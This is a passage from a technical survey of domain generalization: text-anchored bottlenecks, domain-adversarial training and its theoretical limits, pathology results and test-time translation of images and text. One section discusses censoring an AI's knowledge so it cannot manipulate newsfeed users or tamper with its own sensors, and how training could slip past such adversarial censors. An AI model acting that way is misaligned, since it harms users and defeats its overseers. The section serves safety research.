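Another way to guide compression is to use targets from outside the training images. In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP's text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a list of numbers, which serves as a fixed target, or anchor, for all images of dogs, including photographs, cartoons and sketches.

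The image encoder then learns from a loss with three parts. The first pulls each image's encoding towards the anchor of its own class and away from the other anchors. The second aligns the average encoding of each class with its anchor. The third causes most of the compression by favouring a long average vector within each class. Every encoding has length 1, so the average also has length 1 if they all point the same way, but two encodings at right angles have an average of length about 0.71.

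Lyou and colleagues trained on some domains of each benchmark and tested on the others. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard image network.

| Benchmark | What changes between domains | Best earlier method | Text-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Source dataset | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| PACS | Style, such as photograph or sketch | 89.4% | 96.9% |
| OfficeHome | Style | 74.4% | 79.0% |
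| TerraIncognita | Camera location | 53.5% | 59.9% |
| DomainNet | Style | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| NICO++ | Background | 82.6% | 95.7% |

The compression term accounts for much of the improvement. On DomainNet, adding it to the first part of the loss raised accuracy from 35.5% to 57.6%. Some of the networks' original training data may have resembled the test domains, which would inflate the scores. To reduce this risk, Lyou and colleagues also tested DINOv2, which was trained without labels and is less likely to have this advantage. The average gain over the best earlier method on four benchmarks was smaller, from 81.3% to 84.9%.

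Their theory penalises I(Z;X|Y), the information about the input that remains once the label is known, instead of I(Z;X). They argue that this directly suppresses spurious details. However, for any encoding computed from the input alone,

I(Z;X|Y) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y),

so the change amounts to a different setting of β. In the cow example, the background costs 0.29 bits by this measure and the shape 0.47, which leaves the background ahead. The gains must therefore come from something else. Training on several domains probably helps, because a background that predicts the label in photographs may be absent from sketches.

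The fixed anchors also help, even when they have no meaning. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, random anchors gave 76.6% accuracy, higher than any earlier method. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, they gave only 36.4%, so the meaning of the text matters more when there are many classes.

The method sometimes discards context it needs. On OfficeHome it misclassified 7.1% of images that another method, VL2V, got right, though it also correctly classified 13.4% that VL2V got wrong. Its errors included classifying an oven as a printer and a rubbish bin as a bucket, where the surroundings would have made the object easier to recognise.

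### Choosing the compression level without deployment labels

The label's entropy, 3.3 bits for ten digits, sets a limit on compression. The compression term is an upper bound on I(Z;X), so an engineer can monitor this term during training and reduce β if it falls below the label's entropy.

Above that limit, a natural rule is to raise β until accuracy on held-out training data starts to fall. This works when the stable features are fully informative. It does harm in the cow example because the encoder drops the shape at β = 0.20, but accuracy stays at 95% until β reaches 0.71, so the loss can't be seen in the validation results. Validation on held-out training data can also rank methods wrongly. In the cement study, the earlier retention method had the best validation score, 0.83 against 0.81 for the joint version of Ning and colleagues' method, but the joint version did better on the new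 mixes.

If the training data come from several domains, the engineer can hold out whole domains instead. With photographs from three parks, the engineer trains on two at each of several values of β, measures accuracy on the third, and repeats until each park has been held out. The engineer then picks the β with the best average or worst-case accuracy and retrains on all three parks. The result is informative only if the parks differ from one another in the way the deployment setting will differ from them. If accuracy on the held-out park is poor at every β, compression is the wrong remedy.

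Settings chosen on one task can also be reused on another. Lyou and colleagues chose the weights of their compression and alignment terms once, using ResNet-50's validation accuracy on PACS, and kept them for every other dataset and network. They note that separate tuning might have improved some results. Alemi and colleagues suggest choosing β from training data alone. A noisy encoder gives slightly different answers each time, and averaging 12 of them improved accuracy at moderate compression. The best β was roughly where averaging stopped helping, but they did not study the idea further.

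With only one training domain, the engineer has to judge whether a person could label the inputs from the stable features alone. If so, strong compression is reasonable. If not, a low β at least keeps the weaker clues in the encoding. In the cow example, a classifier with β below 0.20 is no more accurate in deployment than one with a higher β, but its encoding still contains the shape. A few labelled deployment images would therefore be enough to retrain its final layer to use the shape.

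## Learning features that look the same in every domain

An information bottleneck penalises all the information that an encoding keeps about the input. If engineers know which domain each input came from, they can instead penalise only the information that reveals the domain. The aim is a domain-invariant representation, one with the same distribution in every domain. The classifier that uses it then receives a familiar mix of features, although the correct answers for those features may have changed.

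### Training an encoder against a domain classifier

Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues described the best-known method, domain-adversarial training, in 2016. It uses three networks: an encoder that turns each input into features Z, a label predictor that predicts the label from Z, and a domain classifier that predicts from Z which domain the input came from.

Suppose engineers have labelled photographs of cows and camels on grass and sand, and unlabelled photographs from a desert where every animal stands on sand. Both sets contain equal numbers of each animal. One round of training goes like this:

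1. The encoder computes features for a mixed batch of labelled and desert photographs.
2. The label predictor guesses the animal in each labelled photograph, with a loss of L_label.
3. The domain classifier guesses which photographs came from the desert, with a loss of L_domain.
4. Training adjusts the label predictor to lower L_label and the domain classifier to lower L_domain.
5. Training adjusts the encoder to lower L_label − αL_domain, where α sets the strength of the penalty. This makes the animal easier to predict from the features and the domain harder.

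Step 5 needs only a small addition to ordinary training, in which gradients pass backwards through the layers and measure how each weight affects the loss. Ganin and colleagues put an extra layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. It leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −α in the backward pass. As the classifier learns to detect the domain, the reversed gradient trains the encoder to produce features that make the domain harder to detect.

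With equal numbers of photographs from each domain, the domain classifier can reach 75% accuracy using the background, because grass appears only in the labelled set. If the encoder drops the background and keeps the animal's shape, the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. A label predictor that relied on the background would label every desert animal a camel and be right half the time. One that used only the shape would be right 90% of the time, if shape is as reliable as in the earlier example.

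Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) relate the method to the Ben-David bound in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. The domain classifier estimates the bound's divergence term, so the method lowers the training error and the divergence together. It does not control the remaining term λ, the best joint error.

In the original cow example, keeping only the background leaves the domain classifier at chance and gives a lower training error than keeping only the shape. Domain-adversarial training therefore favours the background, and the resulting model scores 30% in deployment.

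Even when a domain classifier performs at chance, the features may still contain domain information that a more flexible classifier could find.

### Matching statistics, or matching predictors

Some methods replace the domain classifier with a fixed formula. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes two. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, and the other method reduces a broader measure of difference, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). These methods avoid the contest between two networks, but matching only a few statistics can miss a difference between domains. For example, a feature might be +1 or −1 equally often in one domain and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in another. The mean and variance are the same in both, so CORAL can't detect the difference.

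Invariant risk minimisation, which the previous section compared with the bottleneck, doesn't require the features to have the same distribution. It requires the same predictor to be the best one in every domain. If φ is the encoder, w is a linear classifier that uses its features, and R_d(w, φ) is their error in domain d, the method looks for a pair with low total error for which

R_d(w, φ) ≤ R_d(w′, φ) for every domain d and every other classifier w′.

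The two requirements can lead to opposite choices. In the earlier example of two parks, invariant risk minimisation discards the background because grass is a more reliable sign of a cow in one park than in the other. A method that matches distributions keeps the background if half of each park's photographs show grass. Now suppose that shape always shows whether an animal is a cow, but cows make up half the animals in one park and 90% in the other. Invariant risk minimisation keeps the shape, whereas matching distributions requires the encoder to remove some of the information about it.

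A variant of domain-adversarial training handles both cases by comparing cows only with cows and camels only with camels. But it needs labels in every domain, so it doesn't work when the deployment images are unlabelled.

### Perfect alignment with the labels reversed

Zhao and colleagues show with a small example that low training error and a perfectly invariant representation don't guarantee low deployment error. Each input is a number x. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½ and 0 otherwise. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½ and 0 otherwise. The rule "answer 1 if x is between −½ and 1½" makes no errors in either domain.

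Suppose the encoder adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every deployment input. Both sets of features now lie evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can distinguish them. However, the label is 1 for training features above ½ and for deployment features below ½. The feature 0.75, for instance, stands for −0.25 in training, where the label is 1, and for 1.75 in deployment, where the label is 0. Any answer is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Every classifier h therefore satisfies

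ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1,

where ε_S and ε_T are its error rates in training and deployment. A classifier that makes no errors in training is wrong every time in deployment. In the Ben-David bound, the encoder has raised λ from 0 to 1.

An encoder that mapped each deployment input to 2 − x would have avoided the problem. The features would match just as well, and the label would be 1 for features above ½ in both domains. But nobody could tell from labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data that this encoder is better than the harmful one.

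### When the label frequencies differ

In that example, half the labels are 1 in both domains. If the label frequencies differ, perfect alignment makes errors unavoidable.

Suppose half the animals are cows in training and 90% are cows in deployment. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier built on them predicts "cow" equally often in both. One that predicts "cow" half the time, the right proportion for training, must get at least 40% of the deployment images wrong. Predicting "cow" more often lowers this minimum but raises the minimum error in training by at least as much, so the two error rates always sum to at least 40%, even if every photograph shows the animal clearly.

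Zhao and colleagues prove a general limit for problems with two classes, which also covers partial alignment:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d(P_Y, Q_Y) − d(P_Z, Q_Z)]².

P_Y and Q_Y are the label distributions in training and deployment, and P_Z and Q_Z are the feature distributions. d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The limit applies when the label distributions differ at least as much as the feature distributions do.

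The formula gives a lower bound of about 7% for the cow example with perfect alignment, much weaker than the 40% from the direct argument. For the single-number example it gives 0, even though the errors sum to 1. A low value from the formula therefore doesn't show that alignment is safe.

Zhao and colleagues also ran domain-adversarial training on three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. In all four pairings they plotted, accuracy in the deployment domain rose within ten iterations, then gradually declined while training accuracy kept rising. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding it requires labels from the deployment domain.

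Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, describe the same conflict in terms of information. Let T again record which domain an example came from. The ideal encoding Z would keep all the information about the label Y and none about T, which is generally impossible when the domain itself helps to predict the label. The chain rule for mutual information gives the limit

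I(Z;Y) ≤ H(Y|T) + I(Z;T).

An encoding that hides the domain completely has I(Z;T) = 0, so it can keep at most H(Y|T) = H(Y) − I(Y;T) bits about the label. With equal numbers of images from the two domains in the cow example, the label's entropy H(Y) is 0.88 bits and the domain provides I(Y;T) = 0.15 bits about it, so the encoding can keep at most 0.73 bits. The limit is zero if one hospital sends only slides with tumours and another sends only healthy slides, so an encoding that hides the hospital must also hide the diagnosis.

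### An error that unlabelled data can't reveal

Alignment can fail even when label frequencies match and P(Y|X) stays fixed. Johansson and colleagues trace this to encoders that aren't invertible, meaning the input can't be reconstructed from its encoding. Such an encoder maps different inputs to the same value of Z. The probability of each label at that value is an average over those inputs, weighted by how common each is in the domain. If the mix of inputs changes, P(Y|Z) can change even though P(Y|X) doesn't.

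One of their examples amounts to training a classifier to sort machine parts by size. In training, every large part is red and every small part is blue. In deployment, the colours are reversed. Half the parts are large and half are red in both domains, so an encoder that keeps only colour or only size aligns the two domains perfectly and allows no training errors. In deployment, the classifier that uses colour is always wrong and the one that uses size is always right.

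Johansson and colleagues then derive a bound on deployment error with three terms. Engineers can measure the first two, which are the training error, reweighted to resemble deployment, and the extent to which deployment features fall where there are few training examples. The third is the extra deployment error caused by merging inputs, and measuring it requires deployment labels. This term is zero if the encoder is invertible, but an invertible encoder can't bring domains that share no inputs any closer to overlapping. It is also zero if the lost information matters equally in both domains. Johansson and colleagues suggest keeping it small by training the encoder so that another network can approximately reconstruct the input.

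They also argue that requiring equal distributions is often too strict. If every kind of deployment input occurs in training, ordinary training can succeed even when the frequencies differ. To test this, they trained on all ten handwritten digits and removed some digits from the deployment set. Domain-adversarial training did steadily worse as they removed more digits, even though every remaining digit had appeared in training.

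The method does better when the inputs are unfamiliar. In earlier studies where the deployment images showed digits on top of random photographs, models trained on plain digits alone achieved over 55% accuracy, and adding unlabelled deployment images raised this to over 80%. In Johansson and colleagues' tests, this benefit disappeared as the label frequencies in training and deployment diverged. But the features still contained most of the needed information. Keeping the encoder fixed and refitting only the final classifier with deployment labels brought accuracy close to that of a network trained fully on labelled deployment data.

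### Comparisons with ordinary training

Engineers often have no deployment images and can only align several training domains with one another. For this setting, *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources* (Phung, Le and colleagues, 2021) bounds the error in the unseen domain by the sum of three terms: the average training error, the largest difference between the unseen domain's labelling and that of any training domain, and the distance between the unseen domain's features and the training features. Only the training error is easy to reduce without data from the unseen domain.

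Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested methods in this setting with DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets, each with several domains. They trained on all but one domain of a dataset, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings. Ordinary training, which pools the domains and minimises the average error, scored 67.0%. CORAL scored 67.2%, domain-adversarial training 66.4% and invariant risk minimisation 66.0%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, whichever way they chose the settings.

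This baseline already removed some information. Before training, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly cropped most of the images, changed their colours and turned some of them grey. They describe such changes as a form of feature removal, because a network learns to ignore whatever varies at random.

Results on a dataset of coloured digits suggest that invariance can help if engineers choose the settings well. The relation between colour and label in this dataset changes from one domain to another. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using labelled images from the test domain, which an engineer facing this problem doesn't have, invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. The advantage disappeared when they used only held-out training images, with scores of 51.8% and 52.0%.

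*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports newer results for the same methods on four of the DomainBed datasets. Both sets of results below are average accuracies over those four datasets with ResNet-50.

| Method | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* |
|---|---|---|
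| Ordinary training | 60.4% | 59.8% |
| CORAL | 60.7% | 58.1% |
| MMD | 60.4% | 51.1% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 59.2% | 52.2% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 58.7% | 52.2% |

Ordinary training scored about the same in both studies, but three of the other methods did much worse in the 2026 study. These methods are sensitive to tuning, which probably explains the difference. Switching to a newer network, DeiT-S, raised ordinary training's score to 61.9%, higher than any invariance method in the table.

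Other recent results are closer. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 82.9% for CORAL and 84.1% for ordinary training on PACS, where the style of the pictures changes. On VLCS, where the source dataset changes, CORAL scored 75.6% and ordinary training 74.5%. The combination of invariance and a bottleneck that Ahuja and colleagues recommend was also worse than ordinary training on PACS, at 82.0%, and better on VLCS, at 76.4%.

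*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) kept a pretrained image encoder fixed and found that invariant risk minimisation scored within half a point of ordinary training on three datasets. The paper's method, which adapts to how the causes of the label differ between domains, did better than both. But in a test on photographs from PACS where the whole network was trained, all three methods scored between 95.0% and 95.2%.

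The gains can be larger when a model takes several kinds of input. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations such as video with sound. One of their nine methods reverses gradients both for each kind of input and for the combined features. It recognised actions in an unfamiliar kitchen with 63.0% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for ordinary training and 71.1% for a network trained on that kitchen. Its lead was only about one point for diagnosing motor faults and half a point for judging sentiment. Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer marginal gains overall and that none is consistently best.

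### Large pretrained models

Most of these tests used small or medium-sized networks. A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images may already have seen images from the test domains. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) examined this possibility for CLIP, which matches images with text. A version of CLIP trained on 57 million natural photographs did significantly worse on drawings and other renditions than the usual version. This suggests that the usual version succeeds on them because it has seen similar images.

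In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested a CLIP model on five of the DomainBed datasets. Without further training, it scored 71.5%. Ordinary training on the other domains reduced that to 65.5%, and CORAL, the only invariance method in the comparison, reduced it to 65.0%. The best single method, CLIPood, scored 78.1%. It averages the newly trained weights with the original ones and keeps the model's outputs consistent with its text encoder. Keeping the model close to its original state therefore helped far more than aligning the domains. Even CLIPood scored only 57.1% on images that the original model had matched poorly with their labels, compared with 84.7% on the rest.

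In some cases, revealing the domain may work better than hiding it. If grass indicates a cow in one park and a camel in another, a model that receives the name of the park can use the grass in both. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) shows in theory that this kind of information can lower the best achievable error.

The best evidence for removing domain information from pretrained models comes from pathology. Hospitals use different scanners and stains, which leave traces in every image of a tissue slide. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study by de Jong and colleagues of ten pathology models. For nine of them, an image's hospital could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy, and the models' errors often came from confusing images from the same hospital.

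*Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training removed hospital-specific features and preserved accuracy in classifying disease. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) used a version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to match feature statistics across hospitals. They found consistent improvements for several models and tasks, whether or not they used unlabelled images from the new hospital.

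Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, further trained ten models using their own method. On average, an index of how strongly the models' features reflect biology relative to the hospital rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and the score on 63 diagnostic and prognostic tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. In one model, the features of lymph-node images had clustered by hospital and not by whether cancer was present. After the extra training, they clustered by the presence of cancer instead, even though none of the five hospitals had contributed to that training. These results support removing hospital information in general, rather than domain-adversarial training in particular.

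Removal probably works better here because a scanner or stain has little to do with the disease, whereas turning a photograph into a sketch changes how the object itself looks. The limit on hidden information still applies. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers, its scanner's traces help predict the diagnosis, so removing them lowers accuracy somewhat.

### Censoring what an AI learns about people

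The online post *Censoring out-of-domain representations* proposes using the reversed gradient to limit what an AI knows. The idea came from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organisation. An AI capable of general reasoning may be given a bounded task, such as improving a social network's newsfeed, and find a solution outside the intended domain. For example, it may manipulate the users or tamper with its own sensors so that they register success. Because it is hard to forbid every such action in advance, the post suggests preventing the AI from learning enough about the outside domain to plan them.

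The designers would add networks that try to extract forbidden information from the AI's internal representations, then reverse the gradient so that training erases that information. Erasing all of it could ruin the AI's performance, so they would erase only what exceeds the knowledge of a simple model already known to be safe. For an AI that plays text adventure games, an added network might try to predict human conversations from the AI's representations. Training would penalize the AI only if that network predicted them better than a basic language model. Another example is an AI that does chemistry inside a sealed box and learns only a crude model of the world outside, including its own hardware.

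Limiting what an AI knows hurts its performance more when the task relies more on the forbidden knowledge. An AI doing chemistry in a sealed box needs to know little about people. A newsfeed's success depends on what people choose to read, so information about human psychology helps the AI find the right answer. A strict limit on that information would make the newsfeed worse, while a loose one might leave the AI able to manipulate its users.

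A reply to the post objects that each adversary needs a very specific definition of what lies outside the domain. Otherwise, training will find the best solution that the adversary doesn't detect. For example, if the adversary tests for the ability to predict conversations, the AI might still learn which pictures make people anxious. Another comment concedes that the method isn't robust for extremely capable systems, because it makes learning about the outside world less rewarding but not impossible.

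The same discussion proposes a whitelist, which specifies what the AI may know instead of what it may not:

1. Build a censor that can erase everything the AI knows, for example by training the AI until its outputs look like random bits.
2. Use a second adversary to remove from the censor all information about the permitted domain.
3. Apply the censor to the AI, which should then lose everything except its knowledge of the permitted domain.

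A whitelist would guard against dangers that nobody had listed, but the designers would still have to define the permitted domain with examples, which might make it too narrow or too broad. Some knowledge also applies both inside and outside the permitted domain. The characters in a text adventure behave somewhat like real people, so an AI that understands them has learned something about people. One proposed small test uses a translation program trained between languages A and B and between B and C. Such programs can often translate between A and C without training on that pair, and the test would check whether censoring can block this ability.

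More recently, *Position* (2026) argues for treating such limits on what an AI can do, called capability control, as a research goal separate from alignment. Capability control includes changing a model's representations during training, as well as filtering its training data and monitoring its outputs.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a method that resembles a blacklist to reduce emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow task also produces harmful behaviour elsewhere. They identified a small set of internal features that control this behaviour and penalised the model for strengthening them during training. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without lowering the model's quality. The method works only for behaviour that researchers have already observed and traced to particular features, so the objection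 to specific adversaries also applies here.

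## Translating a novel input into a familiar one

Translation converts each new input into the kind the model was trained on, such as a night photograph into a daytime one or a tweet into a newspaper sentence. Unlike training a model to ignore domain differences, it does not change the model. The converter is usually a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images or texts look like and can produce new ones. It may generate every pixel or word of the new version, whereas redaction leaves most of the input untouched.

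### Adding noise, then removing it

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove random noise from images. If it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, it produces a new image that resembles its training images. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, used such a model as a translator. They trained a diffusion model and a classifier on the same familiar photographs, then froze both. Their method, DDA, first adds noise to an unfamiliar image x₀:

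x_N = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε,

where ε is standard normal noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps N increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise in N steps.

The noise hides small details first. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a = 0.5, so the image and the noise have equal weight. A one-pixel speck that differs from its surroundings by 0.5 is only half as strong as the noise, so it disappears. A patch of 400 pixels with the same contrast survives, because averaging over 400 pixels makes the noise 20 times weaker, which leaves the patch ten times as strong as the remaining noise. At a = 0.01, even the patch is only about as strong as the averaged noise. The diffusion model replaces whatever the noise has hidden with detail typical of its training images.

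Adding too little noise leaves the image unfamiliar to the model, while adding too much destroys the details needed to recognize what it shows. No noise level removes all the unwanted texture and keeps all the objects, because a small object and an unwanted texture can be the same size.

The data processing inequality describes both the gain in familiarity and the loss of information. Adding noise to training images and then applying a perfect denoiser would change the individual images but not their overall distribution. The same procedure therefore can't move deployment images further from the training distribution, as measured by total variation distance. With enough noise, the distance falls to zero, but the output is then a random familiar-looking image that contains no information about the original.

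DDA has two safeguards. At each denoising step, it compares low-resolution versions of the original and the emerging image and adjusts the emerging image to reduce the difference. It also averages the classifier's probabilities for the original and translated images.

Gao and colleagues tested DDA on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of severe corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 29.7%, and that of a stronger network, ConvNeXt-B, from 45.6% to 49.4%. On ten other corruptions, chosen to be unlike the first set, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.4%, but ConvNeXt-T's fell from 47.2% to 46.3%. DiffPure, a similar method designed to remove an attacker's changes, lowered the accuracy of every network on both sets.

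The coarse comparison raised ResNet-50's accuracy on noisy images from 19.5% to 48.7% before any averaging, but lowered it on blurred images from 13.9% to 12.0%. Fog and low contrast were also difficult, and accuracy on them dropped sharply without the averaging step. Fog covers the whole image, so it probably survives any amount of noise that leaves the objects recognisable.

Because DDA treats each image separately, the order of the images doesn't affect its results. Tent, which keeps updating the classifier during use, is much more sensitive to order. With all 15 corruptions mixed, ConvNeXt-T scored 44.2% with DDA. With Tent, it scored 51.9% when images arrived shuffled in batches of 64, but only 1.6% when they arrived sorted by class. DDA's main drawback is that it is slow, taking 13.5 seconds per image on the hardware used, or 2.4 seconds with a faster sampler that lowered ResNet-50's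 accuracy to 27.0%.

*Turn Down the Noise* (Raman, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the same idea by combining diffusion-based translation with updates to the classifier. On small corrupted photographs, this method did an average of 1.7% better than the best earlier method and 18% better than the best method that changes only the input.

### Test-Time Modification

DDA needs a diffusion model trained on the familiar data. Jadon, Niemeijer and Asano (2025), in *Test-Time Modification*, instead use general-purpose image editors that follow written instructions. A common alternative is to generate extra training images for every condition the model might meet, which requires predicting all those conditions. With translation, one description of the training domain serves for every new image. The method has four steps:

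1. The developer gives GPT-5 an outline of the task, the editor, the type of scene and likely problems such as bad weather, and asks for a prompt that will preserve the layout.
2. GPT-5 writes a single prompt. For driving scenes, it asks for a bright, dry, sunny day with every object and the camera angle unchanged.
3. The editor applies this prompt to each new image.
4. The original perception model analyses the result. In segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel, the method averages the model's probabilities for the original and translated images, with equal weight. In object detection and classification, it uses only the translated image.

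The prompt contains both a description of the training domain and an instruction for the editor to remove bad weather, so the developer still needs a rough idea of what will go wrong.

Jadon and colleagues tested five segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in clear daytime weather. The table gives their average scores for the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. Flux.1 Kontext Max is a commercial image editor, and Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 is an open one.

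| Test images | Change from training | No translation | With Flux | With Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Bad weather | 50.4 | 58.8 | 61.4 |
| Dark Zurich | Night | 28.6 | 45.0 | 46.3 |
| BDD100K-Night | Night and place | 29.7 | 43.1 | 44.3 |
| BDD100K | Weather and place | 51.8 | 54.2 | 51.7 |

Translation also helped detect objects in 501 night-time images. The average precision of one detector, Mask R-CNN, rose from 10.2 to 31.8 with Flux and to 19.0 with Qwen. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 36.1% to 60.8%. The best method that changed the training instead reached 46.8%. To turn a drawing of a dog into a realistic image of one, the editor has to identify what the drawing shows, so the editor probably does much of the recognition.

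Qwen did not raise the average score on BDD100K, where both weather and location differ from the training data. It raised the scores of the three weaker segmentation models by 0.8 to 1.9 points and lowered those of the two stronger ones by 1.5 and 3.0. Jadon and colleagues think the main difference between BDD100K and Cityscapes is geographical, and that Flux handles it better. Asking for sunshine can't remove that difference, but the edit can introduce errors. If it shifts the viewpoint, correct segmentation labels end up on the wrong pixels. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026), which tested editing methods built on Qwen-Image-Edit among others, describes cases in which the underlying editor changed the viewpoint significantly.

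Averaging the predictions for the translated and original images matters most when the shift is mild. With Flux and Mask2Former, the strongest segmentation model, using only the translated BDD100K images lowered the score from 58.0 to 55.7, while averaging raised it to 58.7. On ACDC, Mask2Former scored 60.5 on the original images, 60.6 on the translated ones and 64.3 with averaging. Mask2Former must therefore have made different errors on the two versions of each image, and some of the improvement may be the usual benefit of averaging two imperfect predictions.

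The choice of editor also matters. On BDD100K-Night, six editors raised Mask2Former's score from 40.6 to between 42.3 and 49.1. A shortened run of the weakest editor gave 40.1, slightly worse than no translation. Random variation was modest, with a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.6 points across ten translations of the 50 Dark Zurich images, depending on the segmentation model.

Qwen took 90.5 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, which is far too slow for driving. A much smaller editor, Flux.2 Klein 4B, took two seconds and raised Mask2Former's score on BDD100K-Night to 50.9, higher than any of the six. On a newer B200 processor it took 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than five metres.

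### What a translator can and can't add

Jadon and colleagues argue that translation also reduces aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input itself, for example because darkness, snow or another object hides part of the scene. More training data can't remove this kind of uncertainty. As an intuition, they propose that

Var(y|x′,θ) < Var(y|x,θ),

where x is the original image, x′ is the translated one, y is the answer and θ stands for the perception model's parameters.

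The inequality can hold for the model's own predictions, because a clear picture may make the model more confident, but it can't hold on average for the true answer. The editor produces x′ from x, a fixed prompt and random noise, and only x contains information about this particular street. By the data processing inequality, x′ can't contain more information about the true answer than x does. The average variance of the true answer is likewise at least as large given x′ as given x.

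Suppose a night photograph has a dark patch at the roadside, and the visible evidence implies a 20% chance that a pedestrian is standing there. An image editor asked to make the scene a sunny day has to paint something in that spot. If it always paints the likeliest scene, it paints empty pavement and removes every such pedestrian. If it paints a pedestrian 20% of the time, it will be wrong 32% of the time, compared with 20% if it always paints empty pavement. In both cases a detector receives a sharp daytime picture and may report near certainty, even though a 20% chance of a pedestrian is a good reason to slow down.

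Averaging the predictions for the original and the translation restores some of the lost uncertainty. If the detector correctly gives a 20% chance of a pedestrian for the original and 0% for the translation, the average is 10%. Several translations with different random noise would do better, provided that the editor paints pedestrians as often as they occur in such scenes. About two in ten translations would then contain a pedestrian, but making ten translations would take ten times as long as making one.

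The editor can add general knowledge about scenes. For example, two red lights side by side on a dark road usually belong to a car. An editor trained on a vast range of images has probably learned this, but a segmentation model trained only on daytime images may not have. Uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic, and better training could also have reduced it. By supplying the missing knowledge, translation can greatly improve accuracy at night without adding information about the particular street.

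An invented detail can also be fully consistent with the original image. Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) studied this in *HalluGen*, which concerns the restoration of degraded brain scans. They separate inventions that contradict the degraded scan from those that fit it, which can be checked by degrading the restored scan again and comparing the result with the input. They deliberately generated both kinds. In the altered regions, the inventions designed to fit had a mean squared error of 0.003 against the degraded input, lower than the 0.006 for ordinary restorations. But their error against the true scan was 0.041, compared with 0.022 for ordinary restorations. Comparison with the input therefore can't detect these inventions, and detecting them requires the true scan or independent medical knowledge.

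### Rewriting text

*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (O'Brien, Ng and colleagues, 2024) describes a counterpart to image translation for text classifiers, called LLM-TTA (TTA stands for test-time augmentation). A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote four new versions of each text, and a classifier labeled the original and the new versions. The final answer came from averaging the classifier's probabilities or taking a vote.

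They compared a prompt that asks for a plain paraphrase with one that includes 16 unlabelled training examples and asks for a rewrite in the same style, changing details if necessary. The table gives the accuracy on unfamiliar texts of BERT, a small language model they trained as a classifier for each task.

| Task | Original text only | With paraphrases | With rewrites in training style |
|---|---|---|---|
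| Sentiment | 52.1% | 55.2% | 57.2% |
| Toxicity | 53.9% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| News topic | 88.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |

Rewriting inputs in the style of the training data raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points for BERT and 2.7 for T5, a larger classifier, but lowered it by 0.7 points for Falcon, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Older methods, which insert or replace individual words, slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on average.

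In the news task, the unfamiliar texts are the ordinary test articles rewritten as social media posts, so the task measures the effect of style. BERT scored 94.4% on the articles and 88.6% on the posts. LLM-TTA recovered only about a fifth of this loss and lowered accuracy on the ordinary articles by 0.9 points. By the earlier rule, L / (L + G), rewriting every text improves overall accuracy only if more than about 44% of the texts are posts.

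Generating four rewrites of every text takes a lot of compute, though most of the benefit came from the first two. To save more compute, O'Brien and colleagues rewrote a text only when the classifier was uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its probabilities. They set the threshold using labelled texts from the training domain. Rewriting selectively reduced the number of rewrites by an average of 57.7%. In the sentiment task, rewriting 57% of the texts gave an accuracy of 56.4%, compared with 57.2% for rewriting them all. In the news task, rewriting only 4% of the texts kept about half the gain. The drawback is that the system never rewrites a text that the classifier has confidently mislabelled.
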